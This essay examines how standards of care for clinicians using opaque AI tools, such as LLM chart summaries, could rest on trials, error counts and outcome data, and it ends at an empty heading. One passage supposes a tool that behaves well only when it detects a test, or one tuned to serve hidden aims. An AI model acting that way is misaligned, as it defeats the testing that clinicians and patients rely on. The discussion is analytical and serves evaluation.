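# How shared standards of care for using AI tools could form without access to model internals

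## What a standard of care is and what users of AI tools cannot see

A standard of care is the level of care a competent person in a given role must show. If she falls below it and someone is harmed, that counts as negligence. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers all work under such standards. In the past few years, many of them have started using AI tools whose inner workings they cannot examine, and nobody has yet settled what counts as careful use of them. To settle this, a profession has to work mostly from outside the tool, using trials, outcome records, tests on its own cases and accident reports.

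A hospital doctor might start a shift with a patient she has never met, whose electronic record runs to hundreds of notes. A button in the record software produces a summary written by a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text). She has a few minutes before she must decide on treatment. Her position is ordinary. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey that put physician adoption of AI at 81%. What must she do to use the summary carefully?

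A doctor can check an AI summary against the notes, but some errors are much easier to catch than others. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tested a summary tool from Epic, a large supplier of record software, before the hospital put it into use. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries included 46 complaints of missing information and five of false information. In one of the five, a cardiology note graded the narrowing of a patient's aortic valve as severe, but the summary gave it as moderate. A doctor who opens the cardiology note will catch that. Another summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. Because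 that summary has no sentence about the transplant to check, a doctor can find the gap only by reading the notes, which the tool was supposed to spare her.

Kahl and colleagues also conclude that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination (a statement the model made up). The 46 complaints are therefore a minimum, since the physicians could report only the omissions they noticed. Kahl and colleagues advise treating a summary as a starting point, not as a replacement for reading the chart. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a doctor with time to read the whole chart has little need for a summary.

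The San Diego tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, far fewer than current models. Omissions have continued even as that limit has risen. In 2025 Stanford Medicine ran a ten-week pilot of its own tool for writing discharge summaries, which a patient's other doctors use to learn what happened in hospital. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), physicians giving feedback on 100 of these summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

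### Habit, custom and standard

Suppose the doctor always opens the latest note from each specialty before she acts on a summary. This is a private habit, and however good it is, it doesn't bind anyone else, including the doctor who takes over from her in the evening. If most competent hospital doctors did the same, the habit would become professional custom, which means what competent members of a profession ordinarily do.

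American courts have often treated custom in medicine as the standard of care. They looked to methods "generally recognized and accepted by the branch of the profession" in question, as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025). But a practice can be careless even when the whole profession follows it. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a definition that is based on competent care and lets juries override a custom that falls short of it. Under this definition, custom still informs the standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*. States may adopt the change or not, and the abstract in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns physicians that many courts will continue to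 rely heavily on prevailing practice.

For AI summaries there may be no custom to rely on yet. The 81% figure measures how many physicians use AI, not how carefully they use it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint about Epic's summary tool in a seven-hospital system, where 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. With opinion almost evenly split, neither checking nor skipping the check is what competent doctors ordinarily do. If more clinicians become comfortable as the tools become familiar, a custom of light checking could form without anyone having tested whether it is enough.

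A common habit becomes a standard that a profession can teach and patients can rely on only if someone writes it down and someone can enforce it. Stanford Medicine has done part of this with ChatEHR, a system that lets staff ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians get access after training, and that the training video stresses verifying outputs before using them for decisions. Every user has therefore met the rule, but it applies at only one institution and doesn't specify which statements a clinician must verify, against which notes, or what happens if the clinician doesn't.

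A standard of care also does not require a perfect result. It is fairer to compare a tool's output with what a competent doctor would have produced or known without it, which can also contain errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries from physicians and a model for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers found the narratives comparable in quality and preferred neither, though the model's were more likely to contain errors, mostly with low potential for harm. The standard also changes over time. In *The evolving standard*, Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, two solicitors writing about English law, point out that a tool too risky to use today may become hard to justify ignoring once it is reliable and widely adopted.

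English lawyers have also begun to say what careful use might involve. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on AI harms in July 2026. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a professional who does not sufficiently understand an AI tool will find it harder to argue that she used reasonable care and skill. It is unclear how the doctor could meet this requirement, since she can understand only what others let her see of the tool.

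### What is hidden, and from whom

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations, and weights, which are the billions of numbers that training has set and that determine what the model produces. When the model processes a record, it also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The doctor does not see the architecture, weights or activations, which together make up the model internals.

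She also lacks much information that is not part of the model. She does not know what text the developer trained it on, so she cannot tell whether that text covered many patients like hers or almost none. In the San Diego trial, Epic gave the model one fixed set of instructions for every site and specialty. Kahl and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the omissions, since an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different things in a chart.

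AI tools also change, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Stanford's discharge tool stayed in use for six months after its pilot, and the hospital switched it off in April 2026 ahead of a similar product from its record supplier. Physicians could not assume that anything they had learned about where the old tool tended to make mistakes held for the new one. They knew about that switch, but a supplier can also replace the model behind a button that looks the same as before. Shah and colleagues report that Stanford reruns a set of test cases for its fixed, automated tasks whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. An individual doctor has no such test set. Even an unchanged tool can give her a different answer on a second try. Researchers in the seven-hospital study generated summaries twice, and only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning, Yesil Science reports.

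Researchers who study AI audits have names for these differences in what people can see. The definitions here follow Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*:

- Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. Anyone with an account on a public chatbot has it. A hospital has it when it runs a purchased tool on test records. The doctor often has slightly less, because she can choose which notes go in but cannot change the supplier's instructions.
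- White-box access is full access to a model's internals, including the ability to train it further. The developer has it, and so does anyone who downloads a model whose weights the developer has published. Grey-box access covers the partial views in between.
- Outside-the-box access is access to information about a model, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Developers hold nearly all of this and publish some. Hospitals and other large buyers may be able to negotiate for more.

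An evaluator can have white-box access to a model without outside-the-box access, or the reverse. Someone who has all of a model's weights may still not know what data it was trained on, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also points out. Outside evaluators seldom have much of either kind of access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. How much this weakens the assessments is disputed.

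Having the model's weights would not remove the doctor's difficulty. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital runs on its own premises. It is built on Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with published weights, and 1,028 staff took it up in the first five months after the pilot. Holding the weights has the advantage that no outside company can change the model overnight. But there are some 235 billion of them, and no one can read through them to find the ones that cause a summary to leave out a transplant assessment. The hospital's physicians judge an answer as physicians elsewhere do, by reading it and comparing it with the record.

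The developers are better placed than that hospital, though by less than one might expect. They chose the training data and can record every activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations represent, can trace some outputs to recognisable patterns inside the model, but they cannot yet fully explain most outputs. If the San Diego physicians had asked why "severe" became "moderate", the developer could have reproduced every step of the arithmetic and still had no explanation that a cardiologist could use. Developers learn much of what they know about their models by running them on many cases and examining the outputs.

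### Counting errors from the outside

People can at least count errors in outputs if they agree on what an error is, but for summaries they do not. Shah and colleagues call a statement a hallucination if nothing in the record supports it and an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it, and they estimate 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. By that rule, the wrong valve grade in San Diego was an inaccuracy, but Kahl and colleagues classified it as a hallucination. The seven-hospital study instead measured the share of individual facts that an automated detector flagged as hallucinated, which was 11.79%. At about 60 facts per summary, that is roughly seven flagged facts per summary, three times Stanford's hallucinations and inaccuracies combined. Some of the gap may be real, because the tools and records differed, but the published rates are not enough to tell how much.

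The detector also needs scrutiny. It disagreed with physicians on nine of the 295 facts in its validation set, an agreement rate of 96.95%, but those facts came from only five summaries. If about 12% of the facts were false, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physicians about 88% of the time.

Tools that sort cases into two groups, such as those that flag patients who may have a certain disease, allow cleaner measures. Suppose such a tool screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the disease (the numbers are invented):

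| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A doctor who responds to every flag will therefore respond to a false alarm about seven times out of ten, and the tool will not flag ten sick patients.

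AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 50 sick and 950 healthy patients form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In 40 × 855 = 34,200 pairs, the tool flagged only the sick patient. In another 12,350, it flagged both or neither, and each of these ties counts as half. The total is 40,375 out of 47,500, or 0.85. Most real tools give each patient a score instead of a yes or no, which leaves fewer ties, but the calculation is the same.

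These measures do not always change together. If the same tool is used in a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, and it still catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, it will raise 8 true flags and 99 false ones. Its positive predictive value drops from 30% to about 7%, while its sensitivity and AUROC do not change. A buyer who knows only that a tool has an AUROC of 0.85 therefore does not know how often its flags will be right on her own wards.

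All of this needs only black-box access and a trustworthy record of who was really ill. What such counts miss depends partly on sample size. None of the physicians in Stanford's pilot rated a summary as likely to cause severe harm. But if 3% of all summaries were that dangerous, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. In a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, 3% would be 600 patients.

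Each kind of outside evidence should be judged by which failures it can reveal without inspection of the model. A wrong valve grade is visible in the output, and if it happens often enough someone will count it. An omission can't be seen from the summary alone. A very rare error may not appear in any sample that a hospital could practically check, and tests run so far can't detect an error introduced by next month's version. Model inspection, as it can be done today, might also miss some of these failures, so outside evidence has to be compared with that partial inspection rather than a complete one.

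## Whether careful use requires knowing how a tool works

Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether a professional can use a tool carefully when nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. Some think a good enough record of correct answers is sufficient. Others think that decisions about a person's health or liberty require models whose workings people can understand. A standard of care has to take a position, because if an explanation is essential, no amount of outside testing could make it careful for a doctor to rely on today's language models.

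### A good record without an explanation

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential case for relying on a tool's track record. He points out that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, and that theories about why have sometimes misled them. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. London concludes that "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task" (quoted in Theunissen and Browning 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*). If a hospital turns down a more accurate tool because a simpler one is easier to explain, some of its patients will get an avoidable wrong diagnosis.

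Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way over time, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quotes another objection to comparing software with drugs. Researchers often claim that a drug's measured effect carries over to ordinary practice, but a machine-learning model may do badly even in another hospital in the same city. London could accept both points. They mean that someone has to retest a tool in each new hospital and after each change, which is more than doctors expect to do with a drug.

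Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a more general theory along the same lines. It builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, and they can judge its reliability from four indicators:

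- checks of its results against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that the results are not a by-product of some arbitrary feature of the model
- its history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations alone cannot establish trust. To explain an opaque model, engineers usually build a second program that describes the first. A doctor has no more insight into the second program than into the first, so she needs some other reason to believe the description. This is a good argument against explanations from a separate program, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to read directly.

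In this theory, a high score is not enough to make a tool reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUROC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its classifications anyway. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network took no account of either.

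Durán therefore looks at how developers collected their data and tested the model, whether its categories fit what the field already knows, and whether other researchers have debated and replicated the results. A doctor with black-box access can check almost none of this. She needs outside-the-box access, or an institution with that access that she has reason to trust. Under reliabilism, she doesn't need to understand the model's internals, but she still depends on information that the developer holds.

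### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should stop using opaque models for such decisions and build readable ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It requires more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, only about 27% of forms will be free of errors (0.99^130). The score also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Yet a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. A judge could read those rules, see that the current charge is missing and allow for it.

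Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that come in tables with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more from reading the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models can do so well. When outcomes are partly random, as rearrests and equipment failures are, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Her advice to use simple models therefore does not extend to images and language, where very complex neural networks dominate and there is much less randomness, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

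A hospital that buys a readmission risk score could therefore reasonably be expected to ask whether a readable model performs as well. But no readable model can write a summary for the doctor who has several hundred notes and a few minutes, so if she doesn't use an opaque summary, she has to go without one.

### What inspection might add

Someone who could inspect a tool properly might learn four things, and outside evidence substitutes for some of these better than for others.

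Inspection might show how a tool will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Véliz and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that predicts severe cancer for patients from a zip code with a toxic factory. The factory closes and the risk falls, but the model keeps predicting severe cancer. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and a patient who had needless surgery looks just like one whom surgery saved. They say that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. Trials don't require access to the model's internals, but a hospital is unlikely to start one unless it already suspects a problem. Someone who could inspect the model might see that it relies on the zip code and ask whether the factory was still running.

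Inspection might also show whether a model reaches right answers for the right reasons. Researchers once trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. A doctor reading a model that explicitly lowered the risk for asthma would probably have questioned it. A defender of London's view can reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who can safely go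 home. That is true, but a hospital that looks only at test scores can easily miss the difference between these two uses.

A tool may also serve aims that its users don't know about. Véliz and colleagues point out that when a program recommends a course of chemotherapy, the recommendation may reflect a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can tell. The developer may not have hidden this on purpose, but a supplier could also deliberately tune a tool to favour its own drugs. A tester might catch that from outside by swapping the drugs' names and keeping everything else the same. Outside tests are much weaker against a tool that behaves well only when it detects a test, because it will pass even if it is unsafe. Inspecting the tool's internals would in principle help most here, but nobody can yet read the internals of large language models well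 enough to rule out a hidden aim.

Finally, inspection might give the person affected reasons for a decision. *"Just" Accuracy?* (2022) argues that when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, fair procedure requires explainability. If a hospital tells a patient who loses an intensive-care bed only that its ranking is usually right, it has not given him a reason. The same problem arises in court. *From understanding to justifying* (2024), which applies reliabilism to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall, but someone whom a program wrongly links to a crime needs a way to challenge that result.

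In ordinary treatment, patients may instead need to know the reason for their doctor's decision. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, though both are putting safety first. The parents need to know why their doctor is treating or waiting, and the doctor can tell them without explaining the algorithm. For the same reason, Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in the algorithm's result is not enough to justify acting on it.

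### Explanations that mislead

Most current methods of explaining an opaque model leave the model unchanged and add an explanation afterwards. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Rudin objects that the map shows which parts of the image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the map for labelling a photograph "husky" looks almost the same as the map for labelling it "flute". And if an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10%.

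An explanation can also make people trust a tool too much. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out the evidence for this before arguing against it. Explanation methods have produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. People have reported similar levels of trust for real and empty explanations. In some cases, explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to accept machine errors one would otherwise have caught. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) likewise reports that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct major errors when using models that highlight explainability.

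Hatherley and colleagues answer that an explanation can be useful without describing exactly what the model did. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, but other people still rely on them. In one study they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone. With the maps, they were also more likely to follow the tool when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

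The radiologists may have done better because they could look at the highlighted patch and judge for themselves whether it was a lesion. For a chart summary, the equivalent would be a link from each sentence to the note it came from. That would help a doctor catch the wrong valve grade in San Diego, but not the missing transplant assessment.

### Reasonable care and the better predictor

Suppose a doctor overrules a diagnostic tool that tests show is right more often than doctors are, and she turns out to be wrong. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that in English law this does not by itself make her careless. To decide whether she acted reasonably, courts weigh the size of the risk, the severity of the possible harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of what she was doing. The tool's accuracy bears mainly on the size of the risk.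 That accuracy is also an average, so it may hide worse results for patients who were rare in the training data, and a tool that outperforms the average doctor may still be less accurate than a particular doctor with a particular patient.

Berz would recognise a duty to use a tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues guidance on treatments in England) has endorsed it, and the doctor has information about its intended use, data and limits. A duty to follow a particular output would also require that the doctor be able to understand in clinical terms why the tool produced it. Blindly following an output that contradicts the clinical signs could be negligent. Berz's argument covers diagnostic and predictive tools but not generative AI such as the record summary.

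Berz's argument leaves it unclear why a tool that outperforms competent doctors must also outperform the particular doctor in court, since English law, as Berz explains, measures doctors against an ordinary competent doctor. Berz also relies on saliency maps and similar methods to make outputs understandable, and Rudin and others criticise these methods. A doctor could meet Berz's condition with an explanation that had little to do with what the model computed.

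The point about averages is stronger. If a tool does worse than doctors for a certain group, a patient in that group is better off with the doctor's judgement, even though the tool does better overall. But a hospital can find this out from test results broken down by group, without inspecting the model.

Liability rules may also push doctors to follow a tool whatever they think of it. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, compare two imaginary tools: an "Oracle" that gives no reasons and an "AI Colleague" that explains its conclusions as a doctor would. With the Oracle, a doctor who follows a wrong output can share the blame with the manufacturer, but a doctor who overrules a right output takes all of it. If L is full liability and s is the doctor's share when she follows a wrong output, she faces the following:

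| | Oracle is right | Oracle is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | 0 | sL |
| Doctor overrules it | L | 0 |

If the Oracle is right with probability p, following it costs the doctor (1 − p)sL on average and overruling it costs her pL, so following is cheaper whenever p is greater than s/(1 + s). Wei and colleagues use the tool's general accuracy for p, but the calculation also works with the doctor's own estimate for the patient in front of her. If she would bear half the blame for following a wrong output, the threshold is one-third, and she would protect herself by following an output she thought almost twice as likely to be wrong as right. Wei and colleagues call this a new frontier of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient.

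With the Colleague, the doctor is fully liable for any mistake, because the explanation should have let her catch it. Agreeing every time costs her (1 − p)L. If she checks each output instead, she pays when she misses an error or rejects a right answer. Wei and colleagues assume that she catches a share kpE of the errors, where k is her diligence and E is how well the tool explains itself, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that she wrongly rejects a share (1 − k)(1 − pE) of the right answers. Checking is then cheaper if

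k > (1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE].

If a tool is right 70% of the time and the explanation quality E is 0.5, a doctor needs a diligence of about 0.81 for thinking for herself to be worthwhile. If the explanations are perfect, she needs only 0.5. Better explanations therefore make it worthwhile for more doctors.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The payoffs are hypothetical, and Wei and colleagues' formula assumes that better explanations help doctors catch errors. If explanations make clinicians less alert, as some of the studies above suggest, the conclusion could reverse. The two tools also come with different liability rules. If courts held doctors fully liable for following a wrong Oracle, s would be 1 and the threshold would rise to one-half without anyone having to explain anything. A patient would want that threshold if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful.

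### What each side has to show

People who would rely on the record need to show that test results hold up in hospitals that took no part in the tests, after the supplier changes the model, and for groups of patients too small to affect the average. They also need to show that outside tests can catch a mistake like the one about asthma before it harms anyone. And doctors who know only a tool's error rates must be able to tell when to overrule it.

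Experience with a tool might teach users to judge its output, but only in part. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mainly about the military, argues that people with well-developed judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they have some minimum knowledge of what the systems do. This is plausible for mistakes that users discover. But a doctor who reads AI summaries learns nothing from an omission she never discovers, so years of reading them could make her more confident without making her better at judging them.

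People who want inspection need to show that it leads to better decisions. For risk scores, they can build a readable model and compare its accuracy with the opaque one, as Rudin did for rearrests. For explanations added afterwards, they need trials in which some clinicians get a tool with its error rates and others get the same tool with error rates and explanations. Explanations help if the second group catches more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. For language models, they need to show that testers who can see the internals find dangerous behaviour that equally skilled testers miss from outside. The worry about defensive medicine also needs evidence, since Wei and colleagues' model includes no data on whether doctors follow opaque tools to protect themselves.

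## Controlled trials and the drugs medicine could not explain

Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and psychiatrists have given lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers still can't fully explain how either works. Yet doctors largely agree on when to give them, how much, and what to watch for. A doctor who gives a careless dose of lithium can be negligent even though no expert witness could say exactly what lithium does in the brain. Some of these norms grew out of long experience, but the norms for newer drugs rest mostly on controlled trials, which compare patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't.

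### From grateful letters to randomised trials

In the 1930s an American manufacturer sold Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail, as a cure for diabetes, and some diabetics took it instead of insulin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, accused him of fraud, and he produced letters from grateful customers. Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that officials matched a selection of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The manufacturer still won, because the law required proof that he had meant to deceive, and Banbar stayed on sale until Congress changed the law in 1938.

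The 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could go ahead if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in many countries, Congress also required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. By 1970 the FDA expected companies to submit randomised trials, according to a history published by Taylor & Francis. The new requirement also applied to drugs already in use, and government contractors tested those approved between 1938 and 1962, as Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes.

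In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. Junod gives an important early example from Britain after the Second World War, when the country could not afford enough of the antibiotic streptomycin for all its tuberculosis patients. The shortage helped the statistician Austin Bradford Hill justify assigning the drug at random. With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance in everything except the treatment, including things nobody has thought to measure. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause, so a trial can support the use of a drug even when nobody understands how it works.

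As late as 1934, Junod writes, state courts held doctors to accepted methods and treated experiments as a form of malpractice. The following year Michigan's Supreme Court allowed experiments if the patient consented and the experiment did not "vary too radically" from accepted procedure. If courts had kept to the older view, doctors could not lawfully have run the trials that later showed some accepted methods to be harmful.

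### The label as a shared instruction

Under the 1962 law, a company must show that its drug works for the use it is sold for. Every doctor can then read on the label what the drug is for, the dose, which patients shouldn't take it and the known side effects. Federal regulations require a label to rest on human data where possible, and forbid it from suggesting a use without substantial evidence that the drug is effective for it (eCFR, *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*). Companies must correct a label when new information makes it misleading. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) added a short highlights section and a table of contents to labels, so that doctors could find what they needed.

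The rules also cover drugs whose mechanism is unknown. The eCFR requires the label to state that this information is lacking, but the company can still sell the drug. A doctor who takes over a patient in the evening can therefore follow the same instructions as the doctor who prescribed the drug that morning, and neither needs to know how it works.

American doctors may also prescribe a drug for uses not on its label, and often do. They then need other evidence, because the trials behind the label tested different uses.

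### The trial that contradicted the theory

A trial can also overturn a treatment that doctors believe they understand. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, so it seemed the drugs would save lives. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, by Pratt and Moye, describes the study that tested this idea, which is known as CAST.

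Twenty-seven centres began randomising patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave the drugs openly to find patients who responded. Only those patients were randomised to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking. So by the measure doctors were using, the drugs had already worked in every patient who was randomised.

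In April 1989 the investigators stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths.

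An individual cardiologist could hardly have discovered that the drugs were increasing deaths. With 20 such patients on the drugs, she would have expected to lose one or two in ten months instead of one or none, and deaths are not surprising after a heart attack. The heart traces would have reassured her, because they showed fewer extra beats. Fainting and other non-fatal warning signs were equally common in both groups. The investigators couldn't explain the extra deaths, but they didn't need an explanation to stop the drugs.

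The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against both drugs for heart attack survivors whose extra beats cause few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress those beats. Encainide and moricizine later left the market, according to Wiki Journal Club. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to some other patients, but people with coronary heart disease should not take it.

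CAST supports London's view that careful testing matters more than a plausible theory. Cardiologists in 1987 had no way of telling how incomplete their theory was, even if a full account of the heart would have predicted the deaths, as someone who favours inspection could argue. Researchers who can trace only some of a language model's outputs to patterns inside it are in a similar position.

The trial also shows the danger of a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Extra heartbeats were a surrogate for death. A diagnostic program's AUROC and a physician's rating of a set of notes are also surrogates.

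### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped them spot suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 with standard reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

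Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some would never have harmed anyone. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed because the top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, but the range also includes 1, so the trial has not shown that AI reduces interval cancers.

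Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Researchers cannot count every cancer in a screened population, so they estimate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. With AI that is roughly 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), and without it 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76). The result is easy to misread because finding a harmless cancer at screening raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a decrease that may be due to chance.

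Some of the other extra cancers may be ones that standard reading would have found at the next screening, and finding those early could help. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. That is somewhat reassuring, but as Sánchez notes, none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. In colonoscopy trials, AI similarly helped doctors find more adenomas, growths that can become cancer, but the trials did not follow patients to see whether fewer got cancer or died of it.

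*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one trial of an AI tool that did measure deaths, covering 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 physicians. For one group of patients, physicians received an AI report on the heart trace and a warning if the program predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, against 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the program had classed as high-risk. It was the only randomised trial in the review to report lower mortality as its main outcome. This is about as close as an AI tool has come to the position of an unexplained drug, since the result holds whatever the program was detecting in the traces.

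### A language model in Kenyan clinics

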